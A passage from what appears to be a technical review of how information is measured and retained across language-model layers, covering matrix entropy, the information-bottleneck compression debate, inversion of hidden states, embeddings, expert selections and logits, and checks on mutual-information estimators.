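The earlier positions can supply only what the preceding text reveals about the token. If a later layer contains more information about the token than that, the middle layer must have contained it too, in a form that the linear probe couldn't recover. A fall in the probe's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a decoder has discarded the token.

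### Matrix entropy and the low-entropy middle

Matrix entropy does not require labels. It measures how evenly a set of vectors is spread over different directions. Put *N* vectors in the rows of a matrix *Z* and compute *K* = *ZZ*<sup>T</sup>, which contains the dot product of every pair of vectors. Then divide the eigenvalues of *K* by their sum to get μ₁, …, μ<sub>*N*</sub>. The matrix entropy is

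$$S_1(Z) = -\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mu_i\log_2\mu_i.$$

For two vectors of equal length at right angles, the eigenvalues after this division are ½ and ½, so the matrix entropy is 1 bit. If the two vectors are identical, the eigenvalues are 1 and 0, and the entropy is zero.

*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) applies matrix entropy in two ways. Prompt entropy uses the vectors of all the tokens in one text, so it is low when those vectors are similar. Dataset entropy uses one average vector per text and measures how spread out these averages are.

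In measurements of Pythia, a family of decoders, prompt entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and rose again towards the output. BERT's entropy stayed high throughout. Among Pythia models with 14 million to 1 billion parameters, the larger ones had a deeper dip. The dip also deepened during the training of the 410-million-parameter model, while the earliest layers soon stopped changing.

*Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports a similar pattern in two newer models. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, entropy starts high, drops sharply and then rises to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3 4B Instruct, it also starts high, falls and then rises, peaking at layer 28.

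Skean and colleagues attribute the dip to next-token training. An image model trained to predict the next patch has the same dip, while four vision models trained in other ways improve towards the last layer. However, Mamba and Pythia are both trained to predict the next token but have different architectures, and Mamba's curve is flatter, so the training objective cannot be the whole explanation.

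They also tested each layer's vectors on 32 tasks, including classifying and clustering texts. In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last one, with average gains of 2 to 16 per cent. The best layer was often near the middle. They suggest that middle layers do well by discarding noise while keeping what matters.

Their results don't establish this connection with entropy. BERT's intermediate layers also outperform its last one, although BERT's entropy hardly dips. For Pythia-410M, they report strong relationships between all their measures and task performance. But their main comparison uses distance correlation, which ranges from 0 to 1 and so cannot show whether performance is better where entropy is low or high.

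### Low entropy and lost information

A layer can have very low matrix entropy without losing any information about its input. For example, the vectors (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have a matrix entropy of 1 bit. If a layer adds 10 to the third entry of both, they become (1, 0, 10) and (0, 1, 10) and point in almost the same direction. The matrix entropy falls to less than 0.05 bits, but subtracting 10 from the third entry restores the original vectors exactly.

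Something similar may happen in the middle of a language model. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points within each layer and traced the dip to the residual connections, which add a component's output to its input. Adding a large vector in the same direction at every token would lower the entropy.

The example also shows a problem with one of Skean and colleagues' theorems, which states that the mutual information between inputs and representations cannot exceed the entropy of the representations. This is true of Shannon entropy, but they interpret the limit as matrix entropy. If the two shifted vectors represent two equally likely texts, each vector still identifies its text, so the mutual information is 1 bit, but the matrix entropy is less than 0.05.

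The entropy estimate in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* rises with depth, the opposite trend. It also rises with the number of preceding tokens before levelling off, which takes more tokens in deeper layers. This estimate compares the same position across many sentences, whereas prompt entropy compares different positions in one sentence. Both trends can occur in the same model, because attention can make the tokens within a sentence more alike while making the same position vary more between sentences.

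### Weak representations of meaning in the middle layers

Rizwan and colleagues challenge the idea that language models represent meaning best in their low-entropy middle layers. Their main test compares a sentence, such as "People standing near a table with open pizza boxes", with a paraphrase with different wording and a distractor that changes "open" to "closed". A layer passes if the first sentence and its paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor.

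With vectors averaged over all the tokens in a sentence, the success rate often dipped in the middle layers and then recovered. Failures remained common even in the upper layers on the harder dataset, which includes the pizza example. The embedding models were almost perfect on the easier dataset, where the distractors mostly change a name, but they too struggled with changes to attributes and relations.

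Performance on classification, retrieval and sentence similarity also dipped between about 40 and 60 per cent of the way through the network, where entropy reached its lowest point and began to rise. Performance on these tasks usually peaked in the last few layers, though not always in the very last. Reranking performance stayed almost constant with depth, and clustering performance generally improved.

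Both papers find that the last layer is often not the best choice, but their results for the middle layers differ. Model size may explain part of the difference. Skean and colleagues based their main entropy curves on models with roughly 100 to 400 million parameters, while Rizwan and colleagues used models with 3 to 12 billion. The choice of tasks matters too, because a layer can be good enough for sorting texts by topic and still not separate "open" from "closed".

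One of the embedding models is based on Gemma 3, but each of its positions can draw on the whole text. Its performance has a similar dip in the middle layers, although its entropy stays roughly constant. Performance can therefore be weak without low entropy, and intermediate layers can also outperform the last without it, as in BERT. Testing the vectors on the intended task is a more reliable way to choose a layer than looking for the lowest entropy.

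### Two phases of training

Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby popularised the idea that networks compress their inputs during training. They tracked small networks across the information plane, repeating the measurements with 50 random initialisations. A typical network used the tanh function and had seven hidden layers, with widths falling from 12 units to 2. It learned to sort 4,096 artificial 12-bit patterns into two classes. (*Learning is Forgetting* mistakenly describes the data as MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.)

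Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby describe two phases of training. In the short fitting phase, the layers gain information about the label. Once the training error is small, a much longer compression phase begins, in which the layers lose information about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attribute the change to the gradients that adjust the weights. At first, the average gradient is much larger than its random fluctuations, so the weights move in a consistent direction. Later, the fluctuations dominate, and the weights drift almost at random among values that keep the error low. They believed that this drift causes the compression and largely explains why networks don't overfit.

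Saxe and colleagues objected in 2018, in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, that the compression depended on the activation function and the binning. A single tanh unit shows how this can happen. Give it four equally likely inputs, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, and divide its output into 30 equal bins between −1 and 1:

| Weight | Outputs | Occupied bins | Binned information |
|---|---|---|---|
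| 1 | −0.905, −0.462, 0.462, 0.905 | 4 | 2 bits |
| 4 | −1.000, −0.964, 0.964, 1.000 | 2 | 1 bit |

Weights often grow during training, and here a larger weight pushes the outputs towards the two ends of the range, where they share bins. The estimate falls by 1 bit even though the four outputs are still different. Growing weights and a function that levels off at both ends are enough to cause this fall, without any random drift.

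By contrast, if a unit has unbounded output and only multiplies its input by a weight, larger weights spread the outputs over more bins of the same width, so the binned information rises or stays the same. This doesn't show that such networks never compress, because the estimate would not change if the bins widened in proportion to the outputs. A fixed bin width can therefore make one network appear to compress and hide compression in another.

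Schwartz-Ziv and Tishby partly answered this criticism in the original paper. They acknowledged that mutual information reveals little about a deterministic function and argued for adding a small amount of noise. This makes compression meaningful, but only relative to the noise. Goldfeld and colleagues found that binned estimates track how tightly the hidden states cluster. *Learning is Forgetting* also cites their work as evidence that a network can generalise without compressing. On the whole, the evidence supports the compression phase as a description of how some networks rearrange their hidden states. There is less support for the stronger claim that random drift causes compression and compression causes generalisation.

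Guan and colleagues used the learned-noise measure and found that the information retained by an LSTM also rose early in training and then fell, while BERT's stayed nearly stable. The LSTM's curve resembles the two phases, but part of it could come from the embeddings changing scale during training. BERT's stability is less surprising, because it was already pre-trained and needed only fine-tuning, so its curve cannot show whether pre-training has two phases.

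### Large language models on the information plane

*Learning is Forgetting* looks for the two phases in the pre-training of large language models. Its main subject is OLMo2, a family of open models with published checkpoints from throughout training. The paper estimates information with a soft version of clustering, which works as follows:

1. Scale every token representation to length 1, keeping only its direction.
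2. Choose 100 random reference points on the sphere of vectors with length 1.
3. Compute the cosine between the token representation and each reference point, divide by a temperature ε, and apply a softmax. The result is a set of 100 weights that add up to 1.
4. Average these weights over all the tokens and compute the entropy of the average.
5. Do the same for each input label separately, such as all occurrences of "and".
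6. Subtract the average entropy for the separate labels from the overall entropy.

The paper divides each entropy by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and averages over the layers. In an invented example with only four reference points, the scaled entropy is 1 if the average weights over all tokens are equal. If the weights for "and" average 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, its scaled entropy is 0.68, so knowing that the token is "and" lowers the scaled entropy by 0.32.

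The temperature makes models of different widths comparable. In a space of *d* dimensions, the cosines between random directions have a standard deviation of about 1/√*d*, so they shrink as the model gets wider. The paper's approximate formula is

$$\varepsilon \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{2d\ln 100}}.$$

Dividing the cosines by this temperature gives values with a standard deviation of about 3 for any width. The estimator also needs much less compute than *k*-means, because the reference points stay fixed and one pass through the model is enough. But it ignores the length of the vectors, and 100 random points can capture only coarse differences in direction.

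The paper uses "complexity" to mean information about the input and "expressivity" to mean information about the output. The input is the current token and up to three tokens before it, and the output is the same number of tokens that follow. For OLMo2 7B, the paper uses 10,000 texts from C4, a large collection of web pages.

Expressivity rises first. Complexity then falls as the model's prediction loss begins to level off, and the model moves towards the diagonal. Expressivity holds steady while complexity falls for single tokens, but both fall for runs of three or four tokens. The pattern is similar with 50 reference points instead of 100 and with two other datasets.

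OLMo2 32B follows a similar path, but after the first phase the 1B model oscillates and slowly moves away from the diagonal. The paper suggests that smaller models lack the capacity to compress so much data. In Pythia, however, the 1.4B model goes through both phases, while the larger 6.9B model is still expanding late in training. Pythia models trained on only about 7.5 per cent as many tokens as OLMo2 1B, so the balance between model size and training data may matter more than size alone.

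### How close to optimal?

*Learning is Forgetting* defines optimality as expressivity divided by complexity, which equals 1 on the diagonal, where the two are equal. It uses the diagonal in place of the true information bottleneck curve, which is intractable to compute for a large language model. The true curve may lie lower, so a perfectly compressed model could have a ratio below 1.

A more serious problem arises when the input label is only the current token. Expressivity cannot exceed complexity if the label includes everything the model has read. But in "The capital of France is", the vector at "is" may contain a lot of information about "Paris" and little about "is". Information about the next token can then exceed information about the current one, so the diagonal is not a true limit for these estimates.

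Longer runs bring a different problem, because each one appears less often in the sample. If every four-token run appeared only once, each label would contain a single token representation, whether the run came before or after the token. Complexity and expressivity would then be equal and their ratio would be exactly 1, whatever the model had learned. The paper finds that models lie closer to the diagonal with longer runs, and warns that its four-token estimates are noisy. Some of that apparent improvement could come from rare labels.

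The rise and fall of complexity in OLMo2 7B is the stronger finding, because the texts and the estimator stay the same throughout. It shows that token representations become less sharply grouped by their recent input during most of pre-training. There is much weaker evidence that pre-training ends close to an optimal compression of the internet.

### Compression and benchmark scores

The paper also compares 47 open models from six families, using their average score on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following. It measures complexity and expressivity with single tokens. The Spearman correlation, which compares how two measures rank the models, gives these results:

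| Measure | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Complexity | −0.38 |
| Expressivity | 0.08 |
| Optimality | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

Preference information measures how much the distribution of a model's token representations differs between preferred and rejected responses. It is calculated on Tulu, a dataset that pairs each prompt with one response of each kind. Post-training increased preference information in Llama models and in Gemma 3, but not consistently in earlier Gemma models.

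Optimality had almost no correlation (0.07) with instruction-following scores, while preference information had a correlation of 0.39. The 0.76 correlation with the average score may partly reflect the dataset, because the preferred responses in Tulu are often more correct or more relevant. A model that distinguishes correct answers from wrong ones should do well on benchmarks.

With a correlation of 0.76, ranking models by preference information would predict much of their benchmark ranking. If the 47 models were independent, the 95 per cent interval would be roughly 0.60 to 0.86. But models in one family often share training data, design and even weights, so the true uncertainty is greater.

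The correlation also cannot show that preference information improves performance. Newer models may have better data and more post-training, which could raise both without one affecting the other. The two could then be strongly correlated across model families even if they were uncorrelated within each family. The paper also reports correlations adjusted for parameter count, but this adjustment does not account for differences in data or post-training.

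Information estimates need only a pass over some text, so they could help developers choose between checkpoints without running every benchmark. This use doesn't depend on whether compression or preference information causes higher scores, but the estimates would have to predict the scores better than the model's ordinary prediction loss, which the same pass provides with almost no extra computation. To test for a causal effect, researchers would need to train otherwise identical models with different amounts of compression or preference information and compare their scores.

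## Recovering the input as a direct test

If a decoder can rebuild a text from a layer's hidden state, the layer has not discarded the text, even if estimates based on noise or clusters show a loss. Rebuilding the input, or inversion, is therefore the most direct way to check a claim that information was lost.

A failed reconstruction proves much less than a successful one, because the decoder may be too weak. In *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) used linear decoders to rebuild small patches of each layer's own input in nine image-recognition networks. In seven of the networks, the decoders recovered nearly all the variation in the patches at the first layer with filters wider than one pixel, but only 10 to 40 per cent at the last such layer. Larger decoders recovered more from layers that reduced their input to fewer numbers,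 so Spiridonov and colleagues treat their figures as lower bounds on what can be recovered.

### Why different prompts get different hidden states

Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts almost never share a last-token representation, so exact inversion is possible in principle. Their proof treats the squared distance between two prompts' representations as a function of the model's weights. This function is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it near every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set that randomly drawn weights have probability zero of landing in. For example, a layer that multiplies its input by a single weight gives the inputs 1 and 2 the same output only if the weight is exactly 0.

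One setting of the weights that separates the two prompts is enough to rule out the remaining case, "zero everywhere". If the prompts differ in their last token, the weights can pass that token's embedding through. If they differ earlier, an attention head can copy the differing token to the last position. Training doesn't undo the result, because a gradient step can reshape the distribution of possible weights but cannot concentrate it on the thin set.

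The proof assumes a finite vocabulary and context length, weights drawn from a continuous distribution, a finite number of training steps with step sizes between 0 and 1, and smooth activation functions such as GELU or tanh. It does not cover plain ReLU. Setting weights by hand can still produce a collision, for example by giving two tokens the same embedding.

The theorem shows that language models are invertible for the inputs that actually occur, but not that a transformer's layers are invertible on all vectors. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) points out that components such as normalisation map different vectors to the same output. But token sequences are isolated points in the space of possible vectors, and a many-to-one function can still map them to different outputs.

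To look for collisions in practice, Nikolaou and colleagues compared the last-token representations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs. No pair was closer than their threshold of 10⁻⁶ in any model or layer. In Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 at the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 at the last. Another table in the paper gives 1.274 for the last layer, also far above the threshold. The increase doesn't necessarily mean that deeper layers separate prompts better, because the distances are not adjusted for vector length.

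Most of those pairs were unrelated texts, so a second test used the ten prompts with the closest representations, with every possible token added to the end of each. The paper reports more than 343 billion pairs per model, again without a collision. That number fits Gemma 3 1B, but GPT-2's smaller vocabulary would give only about 13 billion. Long prompts that differ in a single early word would be a harder test, since information about that word can reach the last position only through attention.

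### Rebuilding a prompt token by token

Nikolaou and colleagues also wrote an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers the exact prompt. It needs the model and the token representations at every position of one layer. Because a decoder's representation at a position depends only on the tokens up to that point, the algorithm can work from left to right:

1. Start with an empty prompt.
2. Choose a candidate for the next token and run the model on the tokens recovered so far plus the candidate.
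3. Compare the result with the observed representation at that position.
4. If the two match within a small tolerance, keep the candidate. Otherwise try another.
5. Repeat for the next position until the prompt is complete.

A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ different 20-token prompts, but this procedure needs at most a million checks. To speed up the search further, the algorithm uses gradients to adjust an artificial embedding so that its representation moves towards the observed one, then tries the real tokens with the nearest embeddings first.

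On GPT-2 Small, SIPIT recovered all 100 of the 20-token prompts, in 28 seconds on average. Trying tokens in random order also worked but took 3,890 seconds. HardPrompts, an older gradient-based method adapted for the comparison, ran for 6,133 seconds and recovered nothing. Anyone who had tried only HardPrompts might have concluded that the hidden states had lost the text.

SIPIT also recovered 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with weights rounded to 4 bits. For Llama, it tried an average of about 270 of the 128,000 tokens in the vocabulary.

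These experiments show that a whole layer retains the text, but not that anyone can recover a prompt from its last-token representation alone, which is the representation the theorem concerns. This is because SIPIT identifies each token from the vector at that token's position. Nikolaou and colleagues leave to future work an efficient algorithm that uses only the last vector.

### Differences too small to use

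An input can be exactly recoverable even when measures show information falling, because recovery can rely on differences that those measures treat as noise. Suppose two equally likely prompts have representations 0.001 apart, like the closest pair at Llama's first layer. An observer sees one of the representations with Gaussian noise added to every entry and has to decide which prompt it came from. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.0001, the observer is wrong about once in 3.5 million attempts, and the noisy vector carries almost exactly 1 bit about which prompt it was. If the standard deviation is 0.01, the observer is wrong 48 per cent of the time, and the vector carries only 0.002 bits.

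SIPIT has the same limit. It is certain to succeed only if the error in each observed vector is less than half the smallest distance between the representations of any two candidate tokens. The learned-noise measure of Guan and colleagues has a tolerance built in, so it can class a word as discarded at a layer even when SIPIT would recover it. "Discarded" here means that the hidden state depends only weakly on the word, and publishing the hidden state could still reveal the word.

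Later layers may ignore small differences too. In *InversionView*, Huang, Panwar and colleagues (2024) found an example in a small transformer they had trained to add three-digit numbers. After the first layer, the vector at the plus sign still differed slightly according to the digits before it. For 982 + 347, the inputs with the closest vectors all began with 98, so those two digits were recoverable. But the vectors for any two inputs differed by at most about 2 per cent of their length. Replacing the vector with its average had almost no effect on the model's answers, so the model made little or no use of this copy of the digits.

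### Sampling the inputs a hidden state cannot tell apart

Huang and colleagues describe the content of a hidden state by finding other inputs that produce nearly the same one. For a vector *z*, they define the set

$$B_\epsilon(z) = \{x : D(f(x), z) \le \epsilon\},$$

where *f*(*x*) is the vector the model computes from input *x*, *D* is a distance and ε is a tolerance. Whatever the inputs in this set have in common is what the vector retains, and whatever varies among them is what it has discarded.

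Listing every input is usually impossible, so the researchers train a decoder to generate inputs from the vector. They add noise and randomness to make the samples more varied, then run each sample through the original model and measure how far the resulting vector is from *z*. This last step rules out bad guesses, but the decoder could still miss some members of the set. To check for this, they went through all 810,000 possible sums in the addition task for each of eight vectors, and found that the decoder gave every input within the tolerance a reasonable probability.

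InversionView offers the closest practical counterpart to *p*(*x*|*s*), the distribution that Guan and colleagues needed and replaced with Gaussian noise. Their noise covers only the area around the actual sentence, whereas InversionView can find a very different input with a similar hidden state. However, because InversionView adds randomness to its sampling, its sample frequencies don't estimate the probabilities in *p*(*x*|*s*).

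In the addition task, one can get from the sets to bits by counting. The 810,000 sums carry 19.6 bits if they are all equally likely. For 550 + 737, the samples for one attention head fall into groups as the tolerance grows. If each group contains exactly the inputs that fit its description, the results are:

| Tolerance | What the inputs share | Number of inputs | Retained | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
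| 0.005 | First number starts with 5, second with 7 | 10,000 | 6.3 bits | 13.3 bits |
| 0.05 | One number starts with 5, the other with 7 | 20,000 | 5.3 bits | 14.3 bits |
| 0.2 | At least one number starts with 5 | 170,000 | 2.3 bits | 17.4 bits |

The order of the two numbers disappears first, which makes sense because it doesn't affect their sum. The tolerance changes how much detail appears to survive, so any figure for retained information needs to be reported with the tolerance used.

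Another small transformer counted how often a given letter appeared in a string. Early in the first layer, the vector at that letter encoded the letter clearly but the count only roughly, so strings with three and four occurrences had similar vectors. The next component moved those vectors much further apart. A small difference can therefore matter if a later component amplifies it, unlike the unused difference at the plus sign. In the second layer, the vector that produced the answer kept the count but largely dropped the letter's identity. Huang and colleagues confirmed that the model computes the count this way by swapping in vectors from other inputs and observing how the answers changed.

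They also tested GPT-2 Small on unfinished sentences in which one person gives something to another and the model has to supply the recipient's name. If Mary and John go to a shop and John hands over a drink, the missing name is "Mary". Earlier researchers had identified 26 attention heads involved in this task and worked out their roles with several specialised experiments. Using InversionView, they interpreted only three of these heads differently. In the addition model, they used it to find that a carry from the ones place did not reliably reach the hundreds place, which explained every error in the first digit of the answer.

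InversionView requires a trained decoder, and a person must compare many samples. The largest model in the study was GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion parameters, and the researchers examined only some of its attention heads.

### Reading the signal or guessing the text

A decoder trained on English can correctly guess words that the hidden state does not contain, such as "Los" before "Angeles". Such a guess raises its accuracy as much as a word it could have recovered only from the hidden state.

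A fairer measure compares two decoders, one trained with the signal and one without it. Suppose the decoder without the signal gives the correct token a probability of 1/16, a loss of 4 bits, and the decoder with the signal gives it 0.9, a loss of 0.15 bits. The signal has supplied the difference, 3.85 bits. Conditional probing uses the same kind of subtraction, with a word's embedding as the baseline.

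Guessing can't explain SIPIT's results, because the algorithm has no model of which texts are likely. Nikolaou and colleagues also tested it on 50 sequences of 100 random tokens from GPT-2's vocabulary, and it recovered every one. If the tokens were drawn uniformly, each sequence contained about 1,560 bits of information, none of which could be inferred from knowledge of English. SIPIT recovered the random sequences faster than ordinary text.

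InversionView uses a decoder that learns what typical inputs look like, so it can guess some tokens without using the vector. Huang and colleagues check each sample with the original model and also compare the probability of each generated token with and without the vector. A token that is equally likely without the vector is probably a guess. Spiridonov and colleagues reduce the problem for images by rebuilding small patches, since a decoder that rebuilds a whole picture can draw on what it has learned about pictures in general. They also shuffle the target patches to measure how well a decoder does when its input is unrelated to them.

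### Text embeddings

Text embeddings compress an entire passage into one vector, usually so that a search system can find passages with similar meanings. In *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023) trained a decoder to reconstruct passages from these vectors, improving its guess over several rounds. This task is harder than SIPIT's because there is no separate vector for each token. The method does not guarantee an exact result.

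The risk of guessing is high here, since a fluent reconstruction may contain a plausible but wrong name or number. Someone with access to the embedding model can check the reconstruction by embedding it and comparing the result with the original vector. A large distance shows that the reconstruction is wrong, but a small one doesn't prove it right, because other passages might have embeddings just as close to the original.

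### Expert selections

A record of which parts of a model were active can reveal most of the text it processed. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, studied gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and uses 4 of 32 experts per layer for each token. They recorded the expert selections for 100 million tokens of web text, in passages of 32 tokens, and trained decoders to recover the tokens from the selections alone.

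There are 35,960 ways to choose 4 experts from 32, so one layer's choice can carry at most 15.1 bits. The measured entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits per token, while identifying one token in the model's vocabulary takes at most 17.6. The choices in different layers share much of their information and also depend on context, so 206 bits is an upper limit on the information in the record of choices, not an estimate of how much that record reveals about the token.

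A decoder that saw the choices for only one token at a time identified 63.1 per cent of tokens, while one that saw the choices for the whole passage identified 91.2 per cent. At the higher rate, a 32-token passage contains about three errors on average. If errors were independent, only 5 per cent of passages would be completely correct, but errors probably cluster.

The 63.1 per cent result is the stronger evidence of leakage, because that decoder could not use neighbouring tokens to fill gaps. Part of the improvement to 91.2 per cent may also reflect leakage, since attention lets a token influence the expert choices for later tokens. The rest could come from the decoder's knowledge of English. Nuriyev and Kulp do not report a baseline that separates these explanations, such as a decoder that sees the correct neighbouring tokens but no expert choices, or a test on random tokens.

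Replacing some of the recorded choices with random experts made recovery less accurate but did not prevent it. The main results assume that an attacker sees all 24 layers and can train on records from the same kind of model.

### Final logits

Logits are the scores a model gives every possible next token before converting them into probabilities. In *What do your logits know?*, Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues (2026) tested how much logits reveal about an image when the model only has to answer yes or no. They asked three models that process both images and text whether an image contained a certain object, then trained linear probes to predict other facts about the image. This is partial inversion, because the probes recover only chosen attributes, not the image itself.

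One dataset contained artificial scenes of coloured shapes, and the other ordinary photographs. These are the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The first, second and fourth columns give accuracy averaged equally over the possible answers, and the third gives the average error in counting the other objects, where lower is better:

| Signal | Colour of the object | Size of the object | Error in counting other objects | Whether a photograph shows a person |
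|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.12 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Best hidden state | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| 2 logits | 0.14 | 0.56 | 1.78 | 0.50 |
| Twice as many logits as layers | 0.85 | 0.81 | 1.27 | 0.73 |
| The same, with only each answer's top 20 visible | 0.45 | 0.66 | 1.58 | 0.52 |

The two main logits, for "yes" and "no", reveal little beyond the answer. With a few dozen more, a probe can recover the object's colour as accurately as it can from the best hidden state. The last row uses only the 20 highest logits, which is all that some commercial services show users. Much less leaks there, but in the tasks the researchers tested, a probe trained on as few as 100 queries could still beat chance. Training on more than about 5,000 queries improved it little.

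The colour information in the logits could come from the question rather than the image, because a question such as "Is there a yellow sphere in the image?" already includes the colour. Fedzechkina and colleagues therefore separated attributes that the question mentioned from those it did not. The probes predicted the mentioned attributes better, but they also predicted the unmentioned ones well above chance. The wording of the question alone can't easily explain this, because the objects in the scenes were varied artificially.

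The result for photographs is less clear-cut, because certain objects tend to appear together. If the logits identify the object in the question as a tennis racket, a probe can use that to predict that the image also shows a person. The researchers excluded questions about people, but a probe can still use this correlation. Testing a probe that receives only the name of the object in the question would show how much of the result depends on it.

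## Checking that a measurement is right

Inversion isn't a practical check for every measurement. It makes sense to test the estimator on data with a known answer before applying it to a language model.

### Data with a known answer

Czyż, Grabowski and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Normal*, built 40 test cases, mostly from distributions for which a formula gives the mutual information. For two Gaussian variables with correlation ρ, the formula is

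$$I(X;Y) = -\tfrac{1}{2}\log_2(1-\rho^2),$$

which gives 0.60 bits at ρ = 0.75. They then distorted the variables with reversible functions, which make estimation harder but leave the mutual information unchanged.

One study tested nine estimators of mutual information with 10,000 samples per test. The widely used KSG method, which relies on the distances between neighbouring samples, did well on Gaussian data when all the variables were correlated with each other. When only two pairs of variables were correlated, its estimate was about 70 per cent of the true value with five variables on each side, and 10 per cent with 25. In a comparison of language models, this underestimate could make the model with wider vectors seem to retain less. Neural estimators, which train a network to tell real pairs of samples from mismatched ones, were more accurate when few variables were correlated.

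But a reversible twist caused errors in the neural estimators too. Czyż and colleagues rotated each point around the origin by an angle that grew with its distance from the origin. The neural estimators had been accurate up to about 7 bits on Gaussian data, but after the twist they became inaccurate at about 3 bits. One layer of a language model may be little more than a twisted copy of another, so an analyst should apply a reversible transformation to the hidden states and check that the estimate stays the same.

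In *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026) found that no estimator was best in every setting. With few variables, nearest-neighbour methods such as KSG beat the neural estimators that compare pairs. Those neural estimators also could not reach high mutual information values. Estimators that model the data itself could, but they overestimated when samples were scarce. The test data should therefore resemble the hidden states in width, sample size and likely amount of information.

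In *A Benchmark Suite for Evaluating Neural Mutual Information Estimators on Unstructured Datasets*, Lee and Rhee (2024) build tests with known mutual information from real images and texts. Suppose we pair each film review with a random review of the same sentiment. If the two sentiments are equally common and every review makes its sentiment clear, each pair shares exactly 1 bit. Choosing the second review from the opposite class 11 per cent of the time lowers this to 0.5 bits. Foresti and colleagues apply the same idea to the features of a trained image network, and it would work equally well with a language model's hidden states.

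Other checks don't require knowing the true value. *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (Song and Ermon, 2020) found that existing neural estimators violated the data-processing inequality and failed to add up information correctly across independent pairs of variables. A simpler check is to shuffle how the samples are paired, which should bring the estimate close to zero.

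### How much a sample can guarantee

Some estimators claim to give a lower bound on mutual information. McAllester and Stratos (2018), in *Formal Limitations on the Measurement of Mutual Information*, proved that no such bound can be large if it must hold with high confidence for every possible distribution. If a bound is valid at least 99 per cent of the time, then with *N* samples it will, at least 96 per cent of the time, be no higher than

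$$2\ln N + 5 \text{ nats}.$$

A related theorem limits lower bounds on KL divergence to ln *N*, where *N* is the number of samples. With a million samples, that limit is about 14 nats (20 bits), and the limit for mutual information is about 33 nats (47 bits). A ten-token text can carry 156 bits, and guaranteeing a lower bound that high on mutual information would take at least 10²² samples.

A sample shows little about how many texts it has missed. A million draws from 100 trillion equally likely texts have only about a 0.5 per cent chance of containing a repeat, so a million texts without a repeat could easily have come from a source of that size, whose entropy is 46.5 bits. Mutual information cannot exceed entropy, so a lower bound that must be valid for every source cannot go much higher than this, however varied the real source is.

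The theorem still allows accurate estimates that rely on assumptions. McAllester and Stratos fit one model to predict *X* alone and another to predict *X* from *Y*, then subtract the second loss from the first. In a Gaussian test with a true value of 106.3 nats, this method gave 104.2. InfoNCE, the neural estimator that Zhu and Rudzicz used for text explanations, gave 4.85, the highest value it can return with a batch size of 128, because its estimates can't exceed the logarithm of the batch size. An InfoNCE estimate that stays close to that logarithm at every layer is probably limited by the batch size.

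The subtraction method gave 54.7 bits for the information between English sentences and their German translations, but a million samples can guarantee at most 47 bits. For mismatched translations it gave −2.6 bits, when the value should be near zero. The method subtracts one loss from another, and both can be too high, so the result is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the information.

Probing for a property rarely comes near these limits, since a label from a set of 17 parts of speech carries at most 4.1 bits. The limits matter when a researcher measures how much of a whole sentence a layer retains.

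### Changing the settings

A ranking of layers may depend on an arbitrary setting, such as the noise level, the tolerance, the number of clusters or the size of the probe. The dispute over binning and compression is the best-known case. Suppose one layer maps positive words to 0 and negative words to 10, while another maps four equally likely words to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. These are the amounts of information about the word that survive Gaussian noise:

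| Standard deviation of the noise | First layer | Second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| 1 | 1 bit | 0.01 bits |

Both rows are correct. The second layer contains more detail, while the first contains a coarser distinction that is harder to destroy. Which layer retains more depends on the setting, so the analyst should repeat the measurement at widely spaced settings and report where the curves cross.

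The learned-noise measure of Guan and colleagues can be checked by varying λ. If the ranking of the words changes, the cause is either non-linearity in the network or an optimiser that has not converged. Running the same λ several times with different random noise distinguishes the two.

Comparisons can be stable even when the values are not. Spiridonov and colleagues tested larger decoders on 20 layers of image networks. Before starting, they required that at least 80 per cent of their measurements barely change between the two largest decoders, but only 63 per cent did. Still, the difference between trained and random weights kept its sign in 18 of the 20 layers when they replaced the linear decoder with the largest one. That difference typically changed by 0.01, so they do not interpret effects smaller than about 0.01.

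### The same measurement on random weights

Running the same measurement on an untrained network shows how much of a result comes from the architecture alone. If the untrained network produces the same curve over depth as the trained one, the curve is not evidence that the model learned to keep or discard anything. The ELMo networks with random contextual layers, discussed earlier, were this kind of baseline for probes.

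Spiridonov and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and fed it the inputs it receives in the trained network. In 10 of 13 models, a linear decoder recovered less on average from the trained layers than from the random ones. The differences were small, and the 95 per cent interval excluded zero in only five models. In two of those five, the decoder recovered more from the trained layers, so the results do not establish that training teaches networks to discard information.

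The random-weight baseline was more informative in a comparison of networks trained to recognise 10 or 100 kinds of object. For the VGG16 architecture, the average share of variation that the decoder recovered was 0.124 lower with 100 classes than with 10. When the measured layers had random weights, it was 0.123 lower. Almost all of the difference therefore came from the inputs those layers received, not from their own weights.

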